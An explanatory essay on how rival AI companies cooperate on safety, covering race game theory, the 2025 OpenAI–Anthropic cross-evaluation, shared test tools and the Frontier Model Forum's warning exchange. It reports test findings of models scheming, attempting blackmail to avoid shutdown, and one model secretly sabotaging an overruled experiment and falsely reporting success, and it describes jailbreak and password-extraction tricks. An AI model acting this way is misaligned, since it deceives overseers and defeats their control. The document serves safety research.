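# How AI companies can encourage cooperation on making AI safe and beneficial

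## Why rival AI companies may need to cooperate on safety

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) cooperate on safety when they take similar precautions, each expecting the others to take them too. They may test a model before selling it, hold back a system that fails the tests, or warn about a newly found danger. They still compete for customers. Much of this cooperation rests on voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires. A common form is the safety framework, a company's published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards.

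The companies that matter most here build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, though experts dispute which models qualify. In the United States, the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Nvidia supplies many of their chips. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are some months behind and mostly release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

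### Why a company may take too little care

Testing uses staff, time and computing power that a company could put into a better product. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, explain why diverting these resources matters more in a race. The first company to release a new kind of system may win customers who later find it costly to switch, and may secure scarce data, hardware and researchers before its rivals do. If one company saves time by testing less, it gets ahead of the others, which gives them a reason to test less too. The companies may end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with all of them selling riskier products. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone gains if all act well but each has a reason not to.

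The argument depends on a first-mover advantage, and Askell and colleagues concede that there may not be one. Latecomers can copy, and they know more about the market. In AI, they can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The 2019 analysis is therefore one of the more pessimistic cases. Askell and colleagues also treat companies as if they cared only about profit, though they do not believe this is true.

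Drug companies, like AI companies, gain from moving quickly, but they generally don't race to the bottom on safety. According to Askell and colleagues, this is most likely because customers, courts and regulators together make unsafe products expensive for their makers. All three put less pressure on AI companies.

Customers can punish a company for selling unsafe products only if they can tell which products are unsafe. An airline passenger cannot inspect the flight software, and the buyer of a large AI model has much the same problem. Accidents can reveal which products are unsafe, but waiting for them is a poor method if one could be catastrophic. Business customers do exert some pressure. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that sells to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that run a chatbot. Competition leads these firms to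 spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may still spend too little, because it collects only part of the benefit. The model covers errors such as bad advice but not catastrophes, so its evidence for customer pressure applies only to milder risks.

Courts work best when an identifiable victim can sue a company that can pay. Faulty brakes can injure a pedestrian who never bought the car, but the pedestrian at least knows which car it was. Some harms from AI, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are too diffuse for any single company to be clearly liable. A disaster may also cost more than the company responsible and its insurers can pay. Since a company cannot lose more than it has, it has less reason to guard against the worst outcomes.

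Regulators need to understand a technology that its own makers find hard to interpret, and a company can move if one country's rules are too strict. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, tests AI models but doesn't license them. The historian Niall Ferguson argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) that the race between companies is not "in any meaningful sense regulated" and that the federal government has resisted states' attempts to regulate it. Even if this overstates the problem, regulation leaves gaps for the companies themselves to fill.

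### An example with two firms

Suppose two firms are developing similar models, and each must choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to test carefully or to rush. Each cell below shows Firm A's payoff, then Firm B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **A rushes** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 5 by rushing and 4 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 1 by being careful. So A does better by rushing, whatever it expects B to do. The same is true for B, so both rush and get 2, when they could each have gotten 4 by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help here, because A would gain by rushing even if it were certain that B would be careful.

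Now raise the payoff for joint care from 4 to 6, perhaps because customers have begun to pay more for AI when the whole industry has a good safety record. A careful firm with a careful rival now gets 6, more than the 5 it could get by rushing. Care still loses if the rival rushes, so the choice turns on what A expects. Let *p* be the probability, in A's view, that B will be careful:

- Care is worth 6*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 5*p*.
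- Rushing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*.

The two are equal at *p* = ½, so A is at least as well off being careful if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to be careful. There are now two stable outcomes, one where both firms are careful and one where both rush. Which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. This game is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone.

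Finally, if the lone careful firm's payoff rises from 1 to 1.5, care is worth 1.5 + 4.5*p*, and the threshold falls to one third. A firm that thinks its rival will probably rush may then take care anyway, because it has less to lose if the rival does rush.

People disagree about which of the two games describes the real race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes two sides that each either build superintelligent AI or hold off. A side that builds alone either wins or causes a disaster that ruins both. If the chance of disaster is high enough, each side prefers to hold off as long as the other does too. That threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if disaster is nine times as bad. Above the threshold, the lone rusher's payoff in the table above would fall from 5 to below 4. However, the result depends largely on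 what the people in charge believe and want. An executive who thinks disaster is very unlikely, or who values winning above almost everything, is still in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Five factors and four strategies

Askell and colleagues use letters where the example has numbers. They name five factors that make cooperation more likely, each of which corresponds to something in the example. *High trust* is a higher *p*. *Shared upside* is a better payoff when firms are careful together, as when it rises from 4 to 6. *Low exposure* is a smaller loss for a firm that turns out to be the only careful one, as when its payoff rises from 1 to 1.5.

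*Low advantage* means that a lone rusher gains less. Cutting the lone rusher's payoff from 5 to 4 lowers the threshold from one third to one fifth. *Shared downside* means that everyone suffers more when everyone rushes. With the lone rusher's payoff back at 5, a small cut in the payoff when everyone rushes, from 2 to 1.75, also lowers the threshold from one third to one fifth.

A companion post, OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), gives examples from other industries. Electronics makers had to give up lead solder to sell in the European Union, so a careful maker lost little if a rival elsewhere kept using it (low exposure). A company that departs from the USB standard gains little because its plug fits almost nothing (low advantage). After the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry set up its own inspectors because one plant's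 failure had hurt the whole industry (shared downside). In the first two cases, regulation or incompatibility discouraged companies from breaking ranks, and AI safety has few equivalents so far.

Companies are more likely to trust rivals that trust them, and distrust spreads in the same way. Repeated dealings also help cooperation, because a company that rushes now can expect its rival to rush later. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some experimental evidence that people behave this way. It analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. A safe move took a player forward one step, while an unsafe move took the player forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised the risk of a setback at the end. Players chose the unsafe move more often after their opponent had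 just done so.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless, the effect in the title, is weaker, because the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. All these findings are exploratory. The data did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance, which concerned the level of risk and the players' attitudes to it.

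From the five factors Askell and colleagues derive four strategies:

- **Communicating risks and benefits.** Some companies may rush because they underrate the danger, or because they think their rivals' interests more opposed to their own than they are. Correcting such beliefs changes the payoffs as a company sees them. It also matters that the concern is common knowledge, so that each company knows the others share it.
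- **Technical collaboration.** A safety method that rivals develop together makes care cheaper for all of them, and the joint work shows each what the others are doing. It has to stay within antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that restrict competition.
- **Transparency.** Companies can explain their release decisions or open their systems to scrutiny. They may admit an external evaluator, an outside organisation that tests models or examines safety practices, or an auditor, who checks whether a company meets a stated standard. Askell and colleagues suggest opening up in small steps, so that neither side ever has much to gain by breaking off.
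- **Incentives to meet standards.** These range from public praise and blame to fines, and could include early access to new computing hardware for companies that comply. Done well, incentives improve all five factors at once.

The list came from reasoning, and in 2019 there was little evidence to test it against. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it also leaves out degrees of care and honest disagreement over whether a company has broken its word.

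### Whether knowing more about rivals makes a race safer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers an earlier argument against transparency. It models a race in which knowledge makes matters worse. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

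When every team knows every team's capability, the leader needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the runner-up. With enmity at 1, a leader whose capability is 0.2 above the runner-up's chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can't tell whether the race is close, so it has less reason to reduce safety.

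In the *Racing to the Precipice* model, two teams with capabilities between 0 and 2 and an enmity of 1 face no risk of disaster if neither knows either team's capability. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both capabilities are public. If the capability range and the enmity are both halved, private knowledge becomes riskier than public knowledge, at 56% compared with 42%. Knowing nothing is always safest in this model, but companies that test their own AI systems learn what those systems can do, so their choice is between private and public knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues find that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low.

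The result depends on the assumptions that the team with the highest score always wins, only the winner's precautions matter, and each team chooses only once. The model also deals with knowledge about capability, not with what happens when a company shows its rivals how thoroughly it tests, which is closer to what Askell and colleagues recommend.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, dropped the first of these assumptions by letting luck play a part, so a small lead improves the odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. In their model, competitors who learn that they are close cut corners on safety, while those who learn that they are far apart feel less pressure to do so. The second effect is stronger unless small leads are nearly decisive, so it is usually safer for competitors to know each other's capabilities.

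In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continually adjust their speed in response to each other. Safety knowledge grows at a steady rate, and a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible once capability outpaces that knowledge. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, holding back is a stable outcome and all-out racing is not. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, but restraint breaks down if a firm can hide its newest models long enough to build a lead before its rival notices. This model seems closer to the present industry than one in which each firm chooses once without seeing the other's choice, since companies watch each other's releases and use their best models internally before releasing them.

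Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, considers a company that finds a dangerous capability in its own model. A public warning lets others prepare, but it also suggests that the company is ahead, which may lead a rival to speed up. The most advanced companies have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often. Ding still finds that voluntary warnings lower the expected risk of an accident when lower risk is the company's only benefit from warning, because it would stay silent if the rival's reaction did more harm than the warning did good. If warnings also bring other rewards, such as a subsidy, they are no longer guaranteed to lower the risk.

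### What one company can do

A company that is careful on its own may achieve little. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies that each gain from arriving early but count only their own share of the danger their speed creates. In the model, three racing companies pass through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that limits research speed, they take 69 months, and the chance is about 4%. If just one company follows the rule, the others slow down by less than the rule requires, and much of the benefit is lost.

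Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario, so the figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. More competitors make the problem worse. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that when the number of firms exceeds a threshold, they all race even though success has a negative expected value for them.

If these models are even roughly right, a company does more for safety by changing what its rivals do than by its own restraint alone. It can influence them through research, product choices, governance and work with others.

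Research includes OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models, and safety studies funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers. Product choices include restricted releases, which give a model only to selected users. In Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic gave a model to people who defend widely used software. Adopting C2PA, a technical standard for recording where an image or video came from, is also a product choice.

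Governance covers the ways a company limits its own actions. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. A foundation has a say in who runs OpenAI, and a trust has a say in who runs Anthropic. Some companies have also let outside evaluators work on their premises or promised to slow down under stated conditions. Work with others includes the warnings that rivals exchange through the Forum, the pledges that companies have made to governments since 2023, and plans for a self-regulatory organisation, through which an industry writes and enforces rules for its own members.

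## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models. Both published their findings on 27 August. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the project as the first major exercise of its kind between AI labs. The project combined technical collaboration and transparency, two of the strategies that Askell and colleagues proposed in 2019. Most of the tests concerned alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, even under pressure or when it has a chance to cheat.

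### How the exercise worked

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answer directly, while o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The Claude models can do either, and OpenAI mostly tested them with reasoning switched on.

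Each company tested the other's models through an application programming interface (API), the channel that software developers pay to use, and did not receive the models themselves. Each company also relaxed some safeguards outside its own models, such as filters, because they would have interrupted the tests. The results therefore apply to models with weaker safeguards than ordinary users would encounter.

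Each company wrote its own report, and they released the two together. This kept "exposure", as Askell and colleagues call it, low, because neither company's weaknesses became public while the other's stayed private. But all six models were already on sale, so the tests could not stop a dangerous release. By the time the reports came out, OpenAI had also launched GPT-5.

### OpenAI's tests of Claude

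**Instruction hierarchy.** The instruction hierarchy is the order in which a language model should prioritize the instructions it gets. The model maker's rules come first, then the system prompt, then the user's requests. A business that builds a product on the model writes the system prompt, which users normally don't see. OpenAI hid a password in the system prompt and tried to get the model to reveal it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 had perfect scores. On a harder version with a secret phrase, the Claude models did as well as o3 and o4-mini or slightly better.

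One attack was a request for an acrostic poem spelling out the password, followed by a long passage about mushrooms. Opus 4 noticed the conflict and wrote an acrostic on the word "mushroom" instead. In another case, it recognised the trick in its reasoning and resolved not to fall for it, but printed the password anyway.

The Claude models also did better than o3 in longer conversations where the user kept pushing against the system prompt. In one of these conversations, the system prompt told the model to speak only in poems, and the user then described a friend having what looked like a severe allergic reaction. Every model dropped the poetry and gave medical advice, which the test counted as a failure.

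**Jailbreaking.** A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model produce forbidden content. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways, for example by translating it or adding distracting instructions. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly the easiest to jailbreak. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read many of the apparent failures and concluded that the automatic grader's mistakes caused most of this gap. In one case, a landlord wanted help hiding discrimination against tenants. Opus 4 recommended applying the same criteria to everyone and cited fair housing law, but the grader marked this as a failure.

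Some of the weakness was real. Both Claude models were most vulnerable to questions phrased in the past tense. They listed tactics for promoting racism when asked which had worked best "in the past", while o3 and o4-mini resisted.

In a milder test, each model played a maths tutor who must not give away the answer. Far-fetched excuses, such as a prize for "Tutor of the Month", fooled none of the seven model versions. In the most effective prompt, the user calmly claimed to be a fellow tutor evaluating the lesson, and this fooled all but one version. Reasoning did not always make a model safer, as Sonnet 4 without reasoning did far better than Opus 4 with it.

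**Hallucination.** A model hallucinates when it presents something false as fact. OpenAI asked the models for details about real people and for answers to short factual questions, without letting them search the internet. The Claude models made few false statements, but they refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. On the questions about people, o3 and o4-mini refused almost ten times less often. The o3 model gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more wrong ones. Asked for a biography of the sculptor Sarah Fisher Ames, Opus 4 replied that it had no reliable information, while o3 wrote one that OpenAI graded as correct. But when a question mentioned "allegations" against the poet Asa Benveniste, o3 accepted the false premise.

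On the short factual questions, o3 and the two Claude models had about the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones. They differed mainly in how often they tried. Suppose two models each get half of their attempted answers right. The cautious one attempts 30 questions out of 100, and gets 15 right and 15 wrong. The bold one attempts all 100, and gets 50 right and 50 wrong. If a right answer is worth 1 point and a wrong one costs *c* points:

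- The cautious model scores 15 − 15*c*.
- The bold model scores 50 − 50*c*.

The bold model is better when *c* is below 1, as it may be in a pub quiz, and the cautious one is better when *c* is above 1, as it would be for drug doses. But when *c* is above 1, both scores are negative, so a model that refused every question would do better than either. Refusing more often is therefore only a partial solution, because a model also has to refuse the questions it would get wrong.

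OpenAI used the term **scheming** for several kinds of deception, including lying, deliberately doing badly on a test, and following the literal wording of a goal in ways that defeat its purpose. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an external evaluator, had built 13 scenarios in which a model carries out a multi-step task. In one, the model can get access to a powerful tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it, and later finds that breaking the promise would produce a much better result. In another, the model is given an impossible programming task and could falsely report that it has finished.

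OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times per model. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest average rates of scheming, while Opus 4 with reasoning and o4-mini had higher rates. When o3 planned to lie, it usually wrote this plainly in its reasoning, which makes lies easier to catch. Opus 4 tended to avoid such explicit wording even when it misled people. Both models sometimes wrote that the situation looked like a test, so they may behave differently in real work.

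### Anthropic's tests of the GPT models

Anthropic focused more on long, unusual conversations. An unofficial summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describes three methods. Automated agents running on Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with the models. Staff also built detailed fictional scenarios by hand, in which the models had opportunities to blackmail someone or leak documents. An investigator agent ran 50 investigations of each model, each about 100 turns long, and chose which problems to look for.

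The models differed most on misuse, where a person wants the model's help to do harm. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini gave simulated users detailed help with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks far more readily than o3 or the Claude models did. According to the summary, getting this help often took little more than a direct request, but heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?*, a German news report, describes a lot of repetition and flimsy excuses, such as a claim to be doing research to prevent harm.

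All the models showed some sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of the truth. In the worst cases, a model first questioned a simulated user's paranoid beliefs but later endorsed them. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most often. Anthropic also tested self-preservation, or whether a model acts to avoid being shut down or replaced. All the models would attempt blackmail to protect themselves if the scenario gave them a strong motive and an obvious opportunity.

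In a test of subtle sabotage, the Claude models succeeded most often, mainly because they were better at complex tasks in general. After accounting for this general ability, o4-mini was relatively effective at sabotage. The o3 model wrongly refused about 4% of extreme borderline requests, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

Anthropic judged o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most measures. This result is more credible because a company has little commercial reason to publish such a finding about a rival. Anthropic was not "acutely concerned" about large-scale sabotage or loss of control with any of the models, but it was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy with every model except o3.

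### What a rival's tests can find

Developers write tests for the failures they expect, and a rival may expect different ones. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's scenarios on whistleblowing, spiritual talk and bizarre behaviour covered areas that OpenAI did not normally prioritise. Most of Anthropic's findings, however, confirmed problems that OpenAI was already working on, such as models being sycophantic or helping with misuse.

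The companies may have learned as much about their tests as about their models. OpenAI's automatic grader worked well on blunt refusals but often incorrectly graded replies that steered the user towards something harmless. These errors affected every model but were more common with Claude. A company that tests only its own models could easily miss a flaw like this. Anthropic also found that testing OpenAI's models had helped it improve its own tools, heise online reports.

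The scores don't show which company's models were safer, because the tests favoured different sides in different ways:

- OpenAI had developed nearly all its scheming scenarios by looking for failures in its own smaller reasoning models. Its staff had also found many of the prompts for the instruction tests by attacking particular models, and then replayed them on Claude. This probably made OpenAI's models look worse, since the tests targeted their known weaknesses.
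- OpenAI's models accept a separate "developer message", which Claude lacks, so OpenAI left it out of the main comparison. With it, o3's score on the tutor test rose above 0.98 and GPT-4.1's above 0.75, on a scale where 1 is perfect.
- Most of Anthropic's tests gave the models their tools in a text format that goes against OpenAI's advice for its API. This may have put o3 and o4-mini at a disadvantage.
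- Anthropic relied heavily on Claude models to summarise and score the conversations, and they may judge replies like their own more kindly.

Most of the settings were also deliberately artificial, so even a fair comparison would be weak evidence of how often these failures happen in normal use. All six models are long out of date, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

### The dispute over access

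On 29 July 2025, between the tests and their publication, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude. The news became public on 1 August. OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in the weeks before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its service to "build a competing product", according to the Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*.

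OpenAI replied that it had used the access for standard benchmarking and safety improvements, according to Crouse's *Claude API Controversy* (2025). It also pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. TechCrunch's *Anthropic cuts off OpenAI's access to its Claude models* reports that Anthropic said it would keep giving OpenAI access for "benchmarking and safety evaluations". Both companies said the dispute had nothing to do with the joint tests, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

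Even so, the dispute points to a problem with any testing between rivals. A tester can use the same requests to check whether a model is safe and to measure how well it writes code, and the company that answers them can't easily tell which the tester cares about. Anthropic's exception for safety work depends on both companies agreeing on what that work includes.

Anthropic welcomed the precedent set by the joint testing but expected closely coordinated efforts to be "a small part of our safety evaluation portfolio", according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* (Crouse, 2025).

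### A second agreement that fell through

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to repeating the exercise in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese news brief on that story, reports that earlier in the year the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement to look for vulnerabilities and dangers in each other's models. Each company would have received API access to the other's released models, but not its unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

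*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the two companies reached the contract stage before dropping the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan, who writes for investors, suggests two obstacles, but these are guesses about what lawyers would worry about, not reports of what the companies said.

The first risk is distillation, since testing gives a rival many of the model's answers, which it could use to train its own model. The promise not to keep data would have addressed this if each side trusted the other to honour it. The added risk also seems limited, because a rival willing to break the rules could collect answers as an ordinary customer.

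Legal liability may be harder to deal with. If a rival warns in writing that a model is dangerous and the company sells it anyway, an injured customer can use the warning in court. Elon Musk, who has also proposed that companies test each other's models, said the liability "would be enormous". This risk gives companies a reason to heed warnings, which would strengthen the weak pressure that courts now put on them, but it also gives them a reason not to invite testing. Companies that stay out of the scheme avoid creating a record of warnings, so Ehsan doubts that such testing can stay voluntary.

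Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, called testing between rivals "the smartest safety idea in months". But Ehsan objects that if two leading companies certify each other, they may do little for safety while making it harder for smaller firms to enter the market.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have run a second joint evaluation as of December 2026, and no third company has joined them. But OpenAI said in September that it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

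### Test tools that anyone can use

A company can also publish its tests and let others run them. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists several such releases since the joint exercise. Petri, released in October 2025, is an open-source tool that uses AI agents to create simulated situations and test how another model behaves in them. Bloom, released in December 2025, generates tests for whatever behaviour a researcher wants to measure. A new version of Petri in January 2026 added 70 scenarios and made it harder for models to recognise that they were being tested. AuditBench, released in March 2026, is a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that researchers can use to check whether their methods find them.

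These tools make testing easier for everyone, and the tester needs only ordinary access to a model, not a contract with its developer. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The team included researchers from Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to classify the results, whereas Anthropic had used Claude in 2025.

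In one scenario, a model working as a research agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on itself, and the project lead has overruled the objection. Lynch and colleagues ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run, it replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported that the experiment had succeeded. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked directly. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never did, though most sometimes interfered openly.

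Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results, partly for a reason that also applied in 2025. They refined the scenario by testing it on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so other models might fail in a version that nobody tried. The samples are also small. If a model never interfered secretly in 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate still extends to about 16%. In 12 of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote that the situation might be a test, more often than any other model.

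Shared tools have tested more companies' models than the joint exercise did, but they require less of the companies, which don't have to relax safeguards for a rival or respond to its findings. A developer could also train its models on the published scenarios, which would improve the scores without necessarily improving behaviour elsewhere. Independent evaluators partly make up for these limits. One of them, METR, lists 2026 evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 alongside *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

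## The Frontier Model Forum: rivals share warnings and fund research

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models to find flaws in six particular systems. But a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may also defeat another's, so the company that finds it could help its rivals by telling them. Leading AI developers can share such warnings through an association called the Frontier Model Forum.

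Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, according to its *Publications* page. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's announcement at the time. These six were still the only members in June 2026, according to *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), written testimony to a US House subcommittee by Meserole, the Forum's executive director. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is a member.

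Members' fees fund the Forum, and members' representatives oversee it, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. It is a non-profit in the US tax category for business associations, not charities. It does not lobby. Its budget is small. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a track record on safety and intends to contribute.

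The Forum has three mandates: to identify good safety practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. It concentrates on large-scale dangers, especially chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Much of its published work falls under the first mandate. For example, a brief from May 2025 describes an emerging consensus on how capable a model must be in biology before it may need further tests or stronger safeguards. Such briefs are only guidance. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a separate standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

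### The information-sharing agreement

A company that warns its rivals may give away trade secrets, expose itself to lawsuits or appear to be colluding with them. The Forum spent about a year working out legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers, and in March 2025 it announced that all of them had signed an agreement. The agreement is voluntary and covers three kinds of information, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

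- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security. Examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the data that a model learns from.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share who may be behind an attack, how it works and what traces it leaves.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control.

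Warnings about capabilities of concern are probably the hardest to share. While reporting a jailbreak reveals little about a company's position in the race, reporting that its newest model can break into well-defended networks also shows rivals how advanced its work is. As in Ding's model of public warnings, that news may lead a rival to speed up. Keeping the warning private doesn't remove this risk, because the company's rivals still receive it.

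Only Forum members receive the information. The Forum says that its legal and technical arrangements keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a Forum issue brief from May, allows recipients to use the information only for listed purposes. They may, for example, use it to improve their safeguards, test their models, watch for intruders or do safety research, but not to build a better product.

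In its public accounts of the agreement, the Forum mentions no penalty for breaking this rule and no outside check on whether members follow it. The main protection may be that members deal with each other repeatedly, so a member caught misusing a warning can expect to receive fewer in future.

The agreement does not require anyone to share anything, and it covers only severe risks specific to frontier AI. Sycophancy, which Anthropic found in most of the models in the 2025 tests, would probably not qualify. Governments are not part of the exchange, although Meserole says many developers have their own voluntary channels to US agencies such as CAISI.

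### How a warning could travel

Even before the agreement, the Forum arranged for researchers at other member companies to hear about several jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing, and about OpenAI's reports on people who misuse its models. The Forum has described these cases only in general terms, so the example below is invented, but it follows the Forum's published rules.

1. **Discovery.** A researcher at Firm A asks its model for code to break into a company's network, and the model refuses. The researcher rewords the request in the past tense, a trick that worked on Claude in 2025, and the model writes the code.
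2. **Assessment.** The researcher repeats the trick to make sure that it works reliably, and finds that the code would help a real attacker. The flaw therefore falls within the agreement's scope.
3. **Decision.** Firm A decides whether to tell the others. It may prefer to repair its own model first, since every additional person who knows the trick could leak it.
4. **Warning.** Firm A sends examples of the prompts through the Forum's channel to the teams that work on safeguards at the other member companies.
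5. **Repair.** Firm B tries the prompts on its own models. If they work, it can write thousands of similar ones, train its model to refuse them and add some to its regular tests. It can also adjust the systems that watch for misuse.

Firm B may also find that its model already resists the trick, as o3 did in 2025, in which case it has lost only a little time. If the trick works, Firm B has learned of the flaw without having to search for it and may fix it before an attacker finds it. xAI and DeepSeek are outside the Forum, so they get no warning through this channel, though their models may have the same flaw.

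Firm B may receive more warnings than it can act on at once, so it needs to know which are urgent. In autumn 2026 the Forum released the first version of a common scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares it to CVSS, the scoring system security teams use to rank flaws in ordinary software. Assessors score each jailbreak on how much capability an attacker gains, how broad that capability is, how easy the jailbreak is to use and how easy it is to discover (Frontier Model Forum, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*).

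A jailbreak that takes weeks of expert work and yields code already found in textbooks would presumably rank low, while one that any beginner could paste in to get a working attack would rank high. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and whether the ratings match real differences in risk. It is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026.

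### What the members have shared

In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Forum reported that members had shared information covered by the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the channel to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, questions that a scientist might ask for good reasons and an attacker for bad ones. In the May 2026 brief, it added that the sharing had led to concrete safety and security improvements at member firms.

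None of the examples is clearly a capability of concern. This fits the prediction that companies will be slowest to share information that reveals their lead, but a short list of examples is weak evidence.

Outsiders can't check much of this. The Forum has not said in these accounts how many warnings its members exchanged, which companies sent them, how quickly the others acted or whether the repairs worked. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether all six companies take part or one sends most of the warnings. Some secrecy is necessary, because attackers could use a public collection of working jailbreaks. But the Forum could publish the number of warnings or the typical time to a repair without helping attackers.

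The research organisation FAR.AI tested four companies' models in July 2026 and found that safeguards still differed widely, even between members of the Forum, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). This indirectly suggests that hearing about a flaw is not enough if a company spends too little on fixing it, though safeguards might differ even more without the shared warnings.

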